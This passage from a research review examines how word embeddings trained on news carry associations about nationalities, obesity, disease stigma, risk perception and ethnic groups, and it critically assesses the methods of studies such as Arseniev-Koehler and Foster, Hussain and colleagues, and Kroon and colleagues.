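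The local press could put the same country's name in quite a different context. *Word differences in news media of lower and higher peace countries* (2023) used machine learning to find the words that best distinguish news from more and less peaceful countries. Words such as "game", "play" and "team" marked the more peaceful group. The words for the less peaceful group were mostly about the state, such as "government", "court" and "law", rather than fighting. The paper calls its reading of these lists speculative, and it does not settle whether a country's conditions produce the words or the words affect the conditions. It does suggest that people in less peaceful countries read about many things besides violence, and foreign newspapers may leave these out.

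Language models associate some nationalities with negative sentiment, possibly because of war reporting. *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (2023) tested six models, each trained on a single language, with sentences that differed only in the nationality they mentioned. Syrian, Israeli and Afghan nationalities consistently received negative sentiment scores. The paper suggests negative news about conflict as a cause but did not test this by changing the training text, so the scores could also come from encyclopedia articles about the wars, social media discussions or older prejudice.

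Text other than news can also record a political conflict. Garg and colleagues used vectors for each decade of the twentieth century and found that the associations of Russian names shifted sharply in the 1950s, at the start of the Cold War, with a smaller shift around the Russian Revolution. The associations of Hispanic names changed more steadily. The vectors came from books and other texts as well as newspapers, so the shift for Russian names can't be attributed to journalism alone.

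### More negative headlines, more positive vectors

*Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (Dukić, Barić and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly a crisis can change a word's associations and why negative news need not make word vectors more negative. The researchers trained skip-gram vectors on about 9.5 million articles from 33 online outlets, with a separate set for each five-year period from 2000 to 2024.

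The pandemic had a clear effect on particular words. From 2015 to 2019, the nouns closest to *varijanta* ("variant") meant "version", "option", "solution", "alternative" and "type". From 2020 to 2024, they meant "delta", "strains", "mutation", "subtype" and "virus". The pandemic is the obvious explanation, because the new neighbours are coronavirus terms and appeared when the virus did. The change is far larger than the yearly drift of country names in Gigaword. The word had acquired a new main use in thousands of articles, whereas a country at war keeps most of its other contexts.

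By contrast, the vectors as a whole generally became more positive over time. For each period, Dukić and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether a text was positive, neutral or negative from the average of its word vectors. They then ran the same classifier on the same test articles using vectors from another period, rotated to align with the originals. Later vectors generally raised the average predicted sentiment, and earlier ones lowered it.

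They also measured the sentiment of the news itself, using a separate language model to label 25,000 articles from each period. The share of negative articles had grown slightly, especially when judged by headlines, but the share of positive articles had also grown, at the expense of neutral ones. For example, if negative articles rose from 20% to 23% of the total and positive articles from 20% to 35%, there would be more negative news, but positive articles would go from equalling negative ones to leading by 12 percentage points. A count of words from a Croatian sentiment dictionary also found a larger share of positive words in recent periods, so the vectors broadly match the text.

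Even if only the negative articles had increased, the vectors of most words might have changed little. The negative words could all have appeared in text about a few subjects, such as the virus or a particular war, without changing the neighbours of words like "school" and "garden". Vectors are also a poor measure of whether a word is positive or negative. "Good" and "bad" have opposite meanings, but training places them close together because both appear before words like "weather", "film" and "news".

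Dukić and colleagues offer several explanations for the more positive tone. Online news may cover more light subjects than it used to, satirical and comic articles may have become more common, or journalists may use more emotional language, both positive and negative, to get a reaction. They did not test these explanations against one another.

The size of the corpus could also have affected the result. The first period has 53 million words and the last has 1.75 billion, and the later vectors separate related words from unrelated ones more clearly. For nouns, the average gap between a word's cosine similarity to a synonym and its similarity to an unrelated word grew from 0.08 to 0.27. If a classifier receives sharper vectors than the ones it was trained on, its output may change even if the mood of the news does not. Training the vectors on a random sample of 53 million words from each period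 would show how much of the shift remains when all the corpora are the same size.

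## Obesity in New York Times reporting

Newspapers came to cover obesity as a crisis, although obesity rates change over decades and, unlike a war or an outbreak of disease, obesity has no clear starting date. In *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, the sociologists Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020) trained word2vec on *New York Times* articles and measured what the model learned about fat and thin bodies. They argued that readers could learn the same things from the news in a similar way.

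### How obesity became an "epidemic"

Americans came to see a lean body as a sign of self-restraint between 1890 and 1910, long before the New York Times articles under study were published. Doctors began to regard excess weight as a medical condition in the 1950s, and in the 1990s it became a public health crisis. News coverage of obesity grew exponentially between 1980 and 2004, following a similar surge in scientific papers. In 1994, press reports about a study of rising obesity rates popularised the phrase "obesity epidemic". In 2001, the US Surgeon General issued a call to action that listed early deaths, health care costs and lost productivity.

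An epidemic is literally an outbreak of an infectious disease. The phrase "obesity epidemic" is a clear case of framing because it suggests contagion and an emergency, while a reporter who writes that obesity rates have risen describes the same trend without suggesting either. The phrase also caught on outside the United States. It was one of the most frequent phrases in a collection of 16,500 British newspaper articles about obesity, according to The Conversation's *How everyday language casually stigmatises obesity and what to do about it*.

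### What the model learned about the phrase

Arseniev-Koehler and Foster collected 103,581 *Times* articles from January 1980 to July 2016 that contained at least one of nine words, including "obese", "overweight", "diet", "fitness" and "fat". They dropped 8,495 articles that mentioned recipes, which left about 93 million words of text. They trained a word2vec model on this text, using the CBOW method with a window of ten words on each side. The model learned a vector of 500 numbers for each of 81,250 words and phrases.

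Before training, software joined words that often occur together into single terms, so "obesity epidemic" got its own vector. Uses of the phrase therefore couldn't directly move the vector for "obesity" closer to the one for "epidemic". The closest neighbours of "obesity epidemic" included "epidemic", "obesity", "aging population", "arms race", "economic woes" and "economic crisis". Arseniev-Koehler and Foster conclude that the model learned to represent the obesity epidemic as a crisis, and they attribute this to sensational reporting.

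The list supports the first part of this better than the second. None of the ten closest neighbours is an infectious disease, so the metaphor seems to have linked the phrase with national problems more than with contagion. "Aging population" is also hardly a sensational phrase. Reporters may use all these terms in similar sentences about trends that worry economists or cost the government money.

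### Projecting a word onto a contrast

To find out what else the model had learned about weight, the researchers built a direction in the vector space for each of four contrasts: masculine to feminine, immoral to moral, unhealthy to healthy, and low to high social class. They defined each end with a list of anchor words, such as "he" and "guy" for masculine and "she" and "lady" for feminine. They then projected each weight-related word onto each direction, which measures how far the word points along it.

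Suppose that vectors have only two numbers and that each end of the gender contrast has two anchor words:

1. Average the feminine anchors. If "she" is (1, 5) and "woman" is (3, 3), the average is (2, 4).
2. Average the masculine anchors. If "he" is (5, 2) and "man" is (5, −2), the average is (5, 0).
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The gender direction is (2, 4) − (5, 0) = (−3, 4), which has a length of 5.
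4. Take the cosine between this direction and the word of interest. If "overweight" is (3, 4), the dot product is −9 + 16 = 7 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 7/25, or 0.28. If "burly" is (12, 5), the dot product is −36 + 20 = −16 and the lengths are 13 and 5, so the cosine is −16/65, or −0.25.

In this example "overweight" leans feminine and "burly" leans masculine. The subtraction removes most of what the two groups of anchors share, such as referring to adults. Averaging several anchors matters because each pair gives a slightly different direction. For example, "she" minus "he" is (−4, 3), while "woman" minus "man" is (−2, 5).

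The score is closely related to WEAT. If all anchor vectors have length 1, it equals the single-word association $s$ divided by the length of the direction, so it ranks words in the same order. Unlike a WEAT effect size, the individual scores also show a shift that all the words share, which mattered for gender.

### Four contrasts, 36 words

The researchers projected 36 words and phrases about weight, eating disorders, exercise and health. They first checked each direction on words whose position on it was obvious, such as "goddess" and "policeman" for gender. They also trained 25 more models, each on a random 90 per cent of the articles, and called a result robust only if it held in all 25.

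| Contrast | Anchor words | Test words on the correct side | Correct in all 25 models | Words for fatness | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 118 | 57 of 60 | 51 of 60 | Feminine | "flabby" and "being overweight" varied |
| Morality | 64 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 | Immoral | None |
| Health | 130 | 55 of 60 | 52 of 60 | Unhealthy | None |
| Social class | 100 | 59 of 60 | 56 of 60 | Low | "flab" and "fat" varied |

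"Obese" was about as feminine as "slender" and "slim". "Muscular", "burly" and "lean" were masculine, and the words for eating disorders were the most feminine. These results fit earlier studies in which people read and coded news articles and found that reports on overweight discuss women more often than men. However, "diet", "exercise", "healthy" and "unhealthy" were also feminine, and the last two had higher average scores than "obese". The model therefore seems to have linked women with the whole subject of bodies and health, not just with fatness. This could happen if diet and fitness stories are more often about women, even if reporters describe fat men and fat women in the same way.

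The health result is the least surprising, since heavy weight correlates with the risk of various diseases and the articles often report research on that link. The differences among words for thin people are more telling. "Slender", "slim" and "lithe" leaned toward healthy and moral, while "skinny" leaned toward unhealthy and immoral. A writer's choice between "slender" and "skinny" can therefore change the associations without changing the basic description.

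### Does the morality direction measure morality?

The ranking of the words from moral to immoral fits poorly with a judgement about self-control. "Dieting" scored as slightly more immoral on average than "obese", although dieting is supposed to show restraint. "Sedentary" scored as more moral than "muscular".

The choice of anchor words may be one reason for the immoral scores. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster took the moral anchors from the purity part of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of moral judgement. The immoral anchors include "sick", "contagious" and "filthy". "Filthy" is also an anchor for the unhealthy end of the health contrast, and "clean" for its healthy end. The morality and health directions have a cosine of 0.55, whereas two random directions in 500 dimensions would usually have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster see this overlap as support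 for the idea that medical and moral judgements of weight reinforce each other, but some of it must come from using words about dirt and disease to define both directions. They got the same results for weight when they repeated the analysis with the theory's full moral vocabulary, which makes the purity words a less likely explanation for the immoral scores.

The class contrast raises a similar doubt. Researchers who read and coded articles had found that news reports present anorexia as a condition of the well-off, but in the vectors, words for eating disorders leaned towards low social class, and "bulimia" was among the lowest. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster suggest that newspapers often discuss health in connection with its financial burden. The directions may also partly measure how negative a word is, since poverty, disease and sin are all bad and "bulimia" appears among words for suffering.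 A fifth direction, from unpleasant to pleasant, would help separate negativity from what the other directions are meant to measure. If "obese" still leaned immoral after researchers removed that direction from every vector, the case for a specifically moral meaning would be stronger.

### How robust the results are

The 25 extra models are only a weak check on whether the results depend on which articles happened to be included, because any two of them share about 90 per cent of their text. Random removal is also a poor test of whether a few articles have a large effect. When Brunet and colleagues experimented on the same newspaper, removing a small, carefully chosen set of articles reversed an association that random removals had not changed.

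As a second check, the researchers found the directions in two other ways. The first, based on the method Bolukbasi and colleagues used for gender, gave almost identical directions, with cosine similarities to the originals of 0.95 to 0.98. It needs paired anchor words, so the researchers couldn't apply it to morality. The second was a classifier trained to separate the two ends of each contrast. For gender, it at first disagreed with the other methods about the weight-related words, despite performing well on the test words. The researchers suspected that anchors such as "he" and "she" were too easy to tell apart. When they added subtler ones, such as "independent" for masculine and "dependent" for feminine, the disagreement disappeared.

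Their explanation is reasonable, and the new anchors didn't change the results of the other two methods. But they revised the classifier's word list after it gave an unexpected answer, so its later agreement is weaker support than agreement on the first attempt would have been. The episode also shows that a method can sort obvious words like "goddess" almost perfectly and still be unreliable for "obese".

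The researchers repeated the analysis on the Google News vectors and got broadly the same results. The associations are therefore not specific to the *Times*, or to a corpus selected for words like "diet" and "fat". Since both sources are news, the comparison can't show whether obesity is more strongly associated with immorality or low class in journalism than in novels, encyclopedias or ordinary conversation.

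### Could readers learn this from the news?

More broadly, Arseniev-Koehler and Foster propose that word2vec models how repeated exposure to frames produces schemata. Frames are in the wording of an article, while schemata are patterns in the mind that people use to fill in what they have not been told. For example, someone who hears only that a person is obese may assume that the person is also poor or lazy.

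They compare training word2vec with reading. The model might be given "obesity is … for health" with the middle word hidden. It averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the missing one, then adjusts the vectors to make the next prediction a little better. People also constantly predict what comes next, and probably learn from their errors. Unlike GloVe, word2vec learns from one short passage at a time, as a reader does. It also spreads each word's meaning over hundreds of numbers, much as the brain is thought to spread a concept over many neurons.

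They acknowledge that the model's likeness to a human reader is limited. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, and people pay more attention to some features of a concept than to others. The model starts from random numbers, whereas readers already have beliefs about weight when they open a newspaper. Readers also watch television and see advertisements.

The experiment shows that a simple learner with no prior beliefs can acquire these associations from the text alone. An explanation of stigma that relies on the news requires this to be true, and it could have been false. But readers may not learn the associations this way. No one reads all 95,000 articles, and readers, unlike word2vec, can disagree with an article or notice that it is quoting a prejudice in order to criticise it.

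Arseniev-Koehler and Foster cite a 2014 experiment by Abigail Saguy and colleagues as evidence about readers. People who read news articles that framed obesity in certain ways expressed more prejudice against fat people than those who read a control article. This is evidence that news influences readers, but it doesn't show that they learn the way word2vec does. To test that, researchers could give groups of people different sets of articles, train a model on each set, and check whether the models predict how the groups' associations differ afterward.

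The *Times* may mostly have passed on these associations, and the vectors don't show that it created them. The researchers themselves say Americans were already making moral judgements about fat some 70 years before the first article in the corpus. Reporters grew up with those judgements and quote doctors and officials who share them.

The journal version, *Machine Learning as a Model for Cultural Learning* (2022), states the claim a little more cautiously in its abstract. The preprint's abstract, two years earlier, had proposed embeddings as a "cognitively plausible model" of what people learn from language. In the journal version, Arseniev-Koehler and Foster wrote that embeddings "can be interpreted as a formal model for cultural learning". Both versions use the same four contrasts and warn that language models can reproduce harmful human biases.

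### Obesity in Australian newspapers over 30 years

The *Times* model combined 36 years of articles, so it can't show whether the associations grew or faded. In *Weight-Biased Language across 30 Years of Australian News Reporting on Obesity*, Grant, Soltani Panah and McCosker (2022) used a closely related method to track such associations in Australian news from 1990 to 2019. They projected weight-related words onto directions for gender, health, social class and common stereotypes, such as "disciplined" against "undisciplined".

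Their search for words such as "fat", "chubby" and "obese" found 242,000 articles. Two researchers checked a sample and estimated that only 39 to 48 per cent of the articles were about weight. A classifier then selected 157,237 for the analysis. The *Times* study searched for some of the same words and removed only recipes, so many of its articles may also have had little to do with obesity.

In the Australian data, the link between obesity and femininity was strongest in the early 1990s and then declined, but "childhood obesity", which appeared in the 2000s, became more feminine over time. The feminine anchors included "mothers" and "motherhood", so this increase may reflect articles about parents more than any view of girls' weight. Words for obesity leaned towards the healthy end of the scale until 1999 and then moved towards the unhealthy end. Negative stereotypes appeared from 1995.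 Grant and colleagues found the biases fairly steady from 2005 to 2019, although public health policy had begun to address weight stigma.

Some of the early values are hard to interpret as a record of public opinion. In 2000–2004 the obesity words leaned strongly towards high social class, with a cosine close to 0.60, but from 2005 they dropped sharply towards the low end. Public opinion about who is fat is unlikely to have changed so quickly. The lean towards the healthy end in the 1990s is just as odd, unless it reflects articles that mentioned obesity while recommending exercise and nutritious food, which are both anchors for that end. The results since 2005 are more trustworthy because they form a steadier pattern.

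### Which diseases lost their stigma

*The Stigma of Diseases* (Best and Arseniev-Koehler, 2023), the largest study of this kind, used word embeddings to measure the stigma of 106 health conditions in 4.7 million news items from 1980 to 2018. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, the news items included television and radio transcripts as well as newspaper articles.

Stigma fell sharply, but only for chronic physical illnesses. In the 1980s, cancers and genetic diseases still had connotations of disgust, immorality and bad character, which have since largely disappeared. Infectious diseases remain close to words for disgust, and mental illnesses, addictions and eating disorders remain close to words for immorality and negative personality traits. Preventable diseases also have strong connotations of this kind, which is consistent with the *Times* results on obesity, which many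 people regard as a matter of self-control.

The large number of conditions covered makes the decline more credible. If news language had become gentler overall, or if later models gave weaker associations for technical reasons, the scores for mental illness should have fallen along with those for cancer. The difference suggests that the media changed how they write about particular diseases. A cancer might lose its negative associations, for example, because reporters describe patients with more respect or write more about new treatments and less about deaths.

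The preprint, *Stigma's Uneven Decline* (2022), analysed 4.5 million articles and 107 conditions and reached slightly different conclusions. It reported that stigma had declined for infectious diseases too, but more slowly than for chronic ones. It also attributed some of the variation in stigma to patients' activism, while the published abstract calls the evidence on advocacy inconclusive. Diseases with stronger advocacy have somewhat lower stigma, but activists may find it easier to organise around a disease that carries less shame.

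According to the American Sociological Association's *Stigma Has Declined for Chronic Diseases but Not for Mental Illnesses* (2023), Best and Arseniev-Koehler found that the remaining associations have barely changed in four decades. They therefore suggest that advocates put more effort into limiting the damage, for example through laws against discrimination in housing, at work and in health care.

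## Do news-trained vectors carry the public's sense of risk?

The studies of obesity and disease had no ratings from readers to compare with their vectors, but psychologists who study risk have collected such ratings since the 1970s by asking people how dangerous they find various technologies and activities. If news exaggerates some dangers and people get their fears partly from the news, vectors trained on news might reproduce those fears.

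### Actual, perceived and reported risk

Actual risk is how often something kills or injures people, perceived risk is how dangerous people think it is, and reported risk is how often and in what words people write about it. Any match between word vectors and actual or perceived risk has to come through reported risk.

Heart disease makes up a far smaller share of newspaper coverage than of deaths, and people also misjudge which causes of death are common. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* reports that people in the UK underestimated avoidable deaths from cancer and cardiovascular disease, and overestimated those from injuries, infections, drugs and alcohol. The paper suggests media coverage as a possible reason. The likely mechanism is availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they remember examples. *CogBias* (2026), reviewing this research,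 notes that people overestimate memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides. But people who are unsure of a number also tend to guess somewhere in the middle, which would produce the same pattern even without media coverage.

Other kinds of text also misrepresent how often things happen. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that people rarely write down what everyone already knows, so text underrepresents likely events and overrepresents unlikely ones. A web crawl or an encyclopedia may therefore exaggerate some dangers too, and neither is a neutral standard for judging news.

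### Predicting ratings from vectors

Bhatia (2019), in *Predicting Risk Perception*, tested whether word vectors contain enough information to predict perceived risk. Participants rated 125 technologies, 125 activities and 200 risks that other participants had named, on a scale from −100 (safe) to +100 (risky). The test has four steps:

1. Average the ratings of each risk source.
2. Look up its word2vec vector, which has 300 numbers.
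3. Fit a regression, which gives each of the 300 positions in the vector a weight, so that the weighted sum comes close to the average rating.
4. Apply the same weights to risk sources left out of the fitting, and compare the predictions with people's ratings.

With 300 weights and only 200 risks, an ordinary regression could match every rating exactly and still be useless for new risks. Regularised regression reduces this problem by penalising large weights. Ridge regression, a common version, minimises

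$$\sum_i(\bar y_i-a-x_i\cdot\beta)^2+\lambda|\beta|^2$$

where $\bar y_i$ is the average rating of risk $i$, $x_i$ is its vector, $\beta$ is the list of weights and $a$ is a constant added to every prediction. A larger $\lambda$ means a heavier penalty.

Bhatia reported accurate predictions for the risks left out. Proietti Mercuri, Krieger and Almeida (2024), in *Exploring Word Embedding in Modeling Risk Perception*, repeated the test on the 200 participant-named risks with the Google News vectors. Ridge regression on the vectors explained 75 per cent of the variance in the ratings. It did equally well on survey answers about nine dimensions of each risk, such as how much dread it causes and whether people are exposed to it voluntarily. With a method that can fit curved relationships, the survey answers explained 85 per cent of the variance and the vectors 76.

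People disagree about what is dangerous, so the average rating is a simplification. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) reanalysed Bhatia's data with a model that sorts raters into groups with different shared views. It found two groups for activities, three for the participant-named risks and four for technologies. But for activities and technologies, more than two-thirds of the raters belonged to a single group, so the average is a fair summary of most people's views there.

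### News, web pages and free associations

The largest test of this kind, *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024), compared vectors trained on several sources. It introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which are ratings of 1,004 risk sources, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. For these norms, 1,506 people each rated 100 risks, giving about 150 ratings per risk. Another 2,360 people each rated 20 risks on the nine survey dimensions.

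Besides text vectors, Hussain and colleagues tested vectors built from free associations, the first words that come to mind when people see a cue word, such as "guns" for "war". The data came from more than 90,000 people and covered 12,282 cues. The researchers counted how often people gave each response to each cue, converted the counts to positive PMI values and compressed the table to 300 numbers per cue. This resembles building vectors from text, with people's responses in place of neighbouring words.

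They then fitted a regularised regression to each set of vectors and tested it on risks it had not seen.

| Source of the predictors | Trained on | Variance explained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey dimensions | No text; people rated each risk | 81.8% | 79.2–84.3 |
| Free-association vectors | People's responses to cue words | 74.9% | 72.2–77.5 |
| GloVe | Common Crawl web pages, over 800 billion tokens | 71.9% | 68.4–75.4 |
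| word2vec | Google News, about 100 billion words | 71.8% | 68.4–75.1 |
| BERT | 11,000 unpublished books and English Wikipedia | 67.7% | 63.9–71.4 |

They also tested fastText vectors trained on Common Crawl. Their average for all four text models implies that fastText explained about 69 per cent.

In this test, the news-trained Google News vectors predict people's fears no better than the web-trained GloVe vectors. If news contained much information about the public's fears that other text lacked, the Google News vectors should have done better. The intervals are about seven points wide, though, so the test could have missed a small advantage.

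The two sets also differ in algorithm and amount of text. GloVe was trained on about eight times as much, and its web pages include news sites. BERT, trained on books and encyclopedia articles with hardly any journalism, scored lowest, but its design is also quite different, so its score isn't clear evidence of a news effect. BERT is best at interpreting words in context, and most of the risks were single words, which Hussain and colleagues placed in a one-line question.

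The free-association vectors are better evidence that a model can learn the public's fears without news. They were built without news articles and from about 100,000 times less data than the text models, but they beat all of them, possibly because people readily give associations they would not bother to write down. However, the participants had presumably read and watched news, which could have somewhat influenced the vectors through their associations.

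GloVe and the free associations together explained 79.4 per cent of the variance, close to the survey's 81.8. Adding free associations to the survey answers raised the figure to 91.0. To find out what the vectors added, Hussain and colleagues examined the part of the ratings that the survey answers did not predict. Much of it was related to emotion and to how common or familiar a word is, and the vectors captured a good deal of both. A word's frequency affects its vector even when its contexts are random, so some of the vectors' success may come from the familiarity of the words and not from how the text describes danger.

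### How the regression can hide a difference

Equal scores mean that both sets of vectors predict people's ratings about equally well. The news vectors could still associate the same things much more strongly with danger. In the invented example below, each word sits on a line from safe to dangerous, and the news vectors place the words twice as far apart.

| Risk source | Average rating | Position in news vectors | Position in web vectors |
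|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 60 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Ladder | 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chess | −40 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A regression can predict all three ratings exactly from either column. It multiplies the news position by 125 or the web position by 250, then subtracts 40. The smaller weight on the news position offsets its stronger association. A regularised regression would penalise the larger weight more, so the two results would be close but not identical.

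The regression cancels out any shift that affects every word equally. If all three news positions rose by 0.3, it would subtract 77.5 instead of 40 and make the same predictions. Proietti Mercuri and colleagues showed this in practice while testing something else. They added the vector for "risk" to the vectors for all 200 risk sources, then tried "USA", "fruit" and a list of ten words that included "danger" and "threat". Ridge regression explained 75 per cent of the variance every time, with the same average error. This test would therefore not detect a newspaper that made everything sound more dangerous. Proietti Mercuri and colleagues describe the Google News vectors as representing "the latent influence of news on risk perceptions", but their experiment can't establish this because it doesn't compare them with vectors trained on other text.

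Exaggeration of only some dangers would be easier to detect. If newspapers made sharks sound deadlier than web pages do, and the public shared that view, the news vectors should predict the rating for sharks better than the web vectors do. But the regression can use 300 numbers, so it may predict the same rating from another pattern in the web vectors.

Fitting a test to human judgements can greatly change what it finds. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, tried to identify dangerous things from the Google News vectors. One method averaged the vectors of known dangerous things and labelled the words nearest to that average as dangerous. It found mostly weapons and no animals, and its F1 score was 0.58. Classifiers trained on people's yes-or-no labels scored about 0.88. They correctly classified rhinoceroses, cocaine and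 hepatitis C as dangerous, and giraffes and zebras as safe.

The gap shows that the vectors contain information about danger that simple closeness misses. However, 177 of the 281 test words were dangerous, so labelling every word as dangerous would give an F1 of 0.77. The simple method did worse than that, and the classifiers did only moderately better.

To compare news with other text, researchers would need a measure that does not learn from ratings. *Semantic projection* (2018) used such a measure to place animals' GloVe vectors on a line from "small" to "large", with the same projection method as the obesity studies. Researchers could place the 1,004 risks on a line from "safe" to "dangerous" in the same way. They could train one algorithm on equal amounts of news and other text, then check which risks lie further towards "dangerous" in the news vectors than in the others. Hussain and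 colleagues did not do this because they wanted to predict ratings as accurately as possible.

### Do the vectors follow deaths or fears?

None of these studies compares word vectors with actual death or injury rates. The closest, *Machine Learning Models for Predicting, Understanding, and Influencing Health Perception* (Aka and Bhatia, 2022), compares people's judgements of diseases with both. Aka and Bhatia took descriptions of 777 health conditions from the website of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and asked 782 people to read ten each, imagine having each condition and rate how bad their health would be.

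Predictions from word2vec vectors correlated with the ratings at 0.69, and those from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, at 0.73. For the 77 conditions with mortality data, predictions from the number of deaths correlated with the ratings at −0.11. For 96 conditions, predictions from a measure that also counts years lived with disability did no better, at 0.10. The number of Google searches for a condition was a somewhat better predictor, at 0.30.

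Aka and Bhatia see this as support for earlier findings that people are poor judges of objective health risks. But the number of deaths depends on how common a disease is as well as how severe it is for each patient. A rare condition that kills everyone who gets it causes few deaths, but a participant who imagines having it should still give it the worst possible rating. The share of patients who die would have been a fairer comparison. The ratings of the 1,004 risks have a similar limitation, because someone can know that terrorism kills few people and still call it very risky.

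Aka and Bhatia also tested whether the description of a disease affects how severe people think it is. They took two descriptions of each of ten conditions, one from the NHS and one from another health website, and randomly assigned 576 people to read one of the 20. For nine of the ten conditions, the model correctly predicted which description would make the condition seem worse. It predicted the size of the difference less well, with a correlation of 0.37 that was not statistically significant. The two descriptions of a condition may have contained different facts, so the effect can't be attributed to wording alone.

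Researchers could test whether news-trained vectors contain the public's errors about risk by comparing actual deaths, people's estimates of those deaths, and word vectors for the same list of hazards. They would measure each hazard's position between "safe" and "dangerous" in news vectors and in vectors from other text. They could then check whether hazards with higher estimates than the actual deaths predict also sit closer to "dangerous" than those deaths predict. Garg and colleagues did something similar for occupations, and found that the Google News vectors and people's stereotypes departed from the workforce figures in the same direction. If, after this adjustment for actual deaths, estimates and positions matched more closely for news than for other text, that would be evidence that news-trained vectors carry the public's exaggerated fears.

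The emotional language in news may also fail to increase with the number of deaths. Bhatia, Slovic and two colleagues analyzed news articles and internet comments and found signs of "psychic numbing", in which people become indifferent to the suffering of large numbers of people, according to Decision Research's *Paul Slovic and Colleagues Receive Best Paper 2021 from Risk Analysis*. A corpus could therefore contain many reports of a deadly disaster without the emotional language that would make it seem worse than a less deadly one.

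### Scoring headlines, articles and speeches

A trained regression can estimate the perceived risk of any word that has a vector. Hussain and colleagues applied their combination of GloVe and free associations to 15,031 BBC headlines from May 2017 to March 2023. They estimated the riskiness of each word and averaged the estimates for each headline. The vectors covered at least three words in every headline, whereas only 65 per cent of headlines contained even one of the 1,004 rated risks and about 16 per cent contained three.

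The headlines with the highest scores were about subjects such as war, murder, attacks and crime. This is plausible, but no readers rated the headlines, so the accuracy of the scores is unknown. An average of separate words also ignores how they fit together, so "Murder rate falls" and "Murder rate rises" would differ only by the scores of "falls" and "rises".

Di Buccio and Neresini (2025), in *Exploring Approaches for Measuring Risk in the News*, compared automatic risk scores with human judgements. Ten researchers in the humanities and social sciences labelled 1,405 English newspaper articles as suggesting no risk, marginal risk or high risk. The best method used fastText vectors trained on Common Crawl and measured how far an article's word vectors lay from "risk", "danger", "hazard", "damage" and "harm". Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the labels, compared with 0.23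 for counting words that began with "risk", "danger", "hazard", "damag" or "harm".

GloVe vectors trained on the articles themselves were much worse than the web-trained vectors at ranking the riskiest articles at the top. But the articles came to well under a million words, far too few to train good vectors, so this result doesn't show that news is a poor source of information about risk.

Bhatia suggested using old newspapers to estimate how people in the past perceived risks. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *Semantic Accounts of Risk Perception*, tried a similar approach with speeches in the British Parliament from 1805 to 2004. They compared the estimated riskiness of the language with events such as the Battle of Waterloo and the two world wars, but put question marks beside some of their explanations. The weights came from present-day ratings, and the vectors from present-day web pages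 and associations, so the results show how risky the speeches would sound to people now, which may differ from how they sounded when they were given.

Language models can also give a risk estimate directly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected estimates of that risk from 241 models and found a median of 10.0 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of the answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among human experts. The paper warns that the answers are not independent judgements, because they probably reflect published expert polls, other training text and developers' choices in aligning the models. The figure also can't be checked against a record of past cases, as estimates for heart disease or homicide can.

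A language model's risk ratings depend on more than its training text. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) changed how willing Google's Gemma model was to gamble by adding vectors to its internal activity, without retraining it. The paper used the same vectors to try to change how risky the model rated acts such as cheating on an exam. A current model's risk ratings are therefore weaker evidence about its training text than a word's position in a static embedding.

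## Ethnic and religious groups in newspapers and tweets

Newspapers can make a group of people sound dangerous, just as they can a disease or a technology. Several teams have trained vectors on news to find out which groups journalists associate with crime, threat or low status. Researchers can compare coverage of a disease with its death rate, but no statistic records how threatening an ethnic or religious group is, so these teams need other evidence that the vectors measure what the articles convey.

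### Minorities in Dutch newspapers

*Guilty by Association* (Kroon, Trilling and Raats, 2021) used word embeddings to measure ethnic stereotypes in Dutch newspapers. It measured how close a group's name lay to words for a stereotype but, unlike WEAT, did not subtract the name's closeness to a set of opposite words. The study found subtle associations of ethnic groups with low status and high threat, according to *Priming Effects of Emotion-Based Group Stigmatization in the News* (Müller and colleagues, 2026).

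Kroon, Trilling and Raats also argued that the newspapers' picture of minorities had become "progressively remote from factual integration outcomes", and so came from how journalists produce news rather than from what was happening in society.

*Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* (*Computational Communication Research*, 2025) explains why such a claim is hard to check. Researchers usually validate an embedding measure by comparing it with outside data, as Garg and colleagues did with occupations and workforce statistics. That comparison doesn't work if researchers expect newspapers to depart from the facts, because a mismatch between the vectors and the statistics could mean either that the newspapers are unfair or that the measure is poor.

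The paper proposes comparing the vectors with what readers take from the text, which it calls semantic validity. This is difficult because an embedding score describes a whole corpus, and nobody can read hundreds of thousands of articles and report which associations they contain.

### Do readers notice what the vectors measure?

To get round this, the researchers behind the 2025 paper ran an experiment with a small set of sentences. They started from an archive of 697,913 German news articles. An earlier study had used it to score ethnic and religious groups by how much closer their names lay to words for admiration than to words for fear. They chose Italians, whose coverage was about evenly balanced between the two emotions. The experiment had three steps:

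1. Collect pairs of sentences that link Italians to an emotion indirectly. In one pair, the first sentence mentions an Italian politician and an "escalation", and the second says that a mayor fears an escalation of violence. The researchers assembled 347 pairs for fear, 347 for admiration and 347 with neither link.
2. Remove all other mentions of Italians from the archive, insert one of the three sets, and train GloVe on the result. They did this 100 times for each set, because a word with only about 300 mentions gets an unstable vector.
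3. Show 1,937 people 50 sentences from one of the sets, and ask how positively the sentences portrayed Italians and how much admiration and fear they expressed.

As with the removal of articles from the *New York Times* archive, only the changed sentences can explain a consistent difference in the scores. The median score was towards fear for the first set and towards admiration for the second. The control set's median fell between the two, though its scores overlapped with those of the second set.

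The readers' judgements mostly matched the vectors. The set of sentences they had read accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in how positive they found the portrayal, 21 per cent for admiration and 16 per cent for fear. Contrary to prediction, the admiring sentences did not make Italians seem any less frightening than the control sentences did. The score places fear and admiration at opposite ends of one scale, so a group that scores higher on admiration automatically scores lower on fear, but the readers did not treat the two as opposites.

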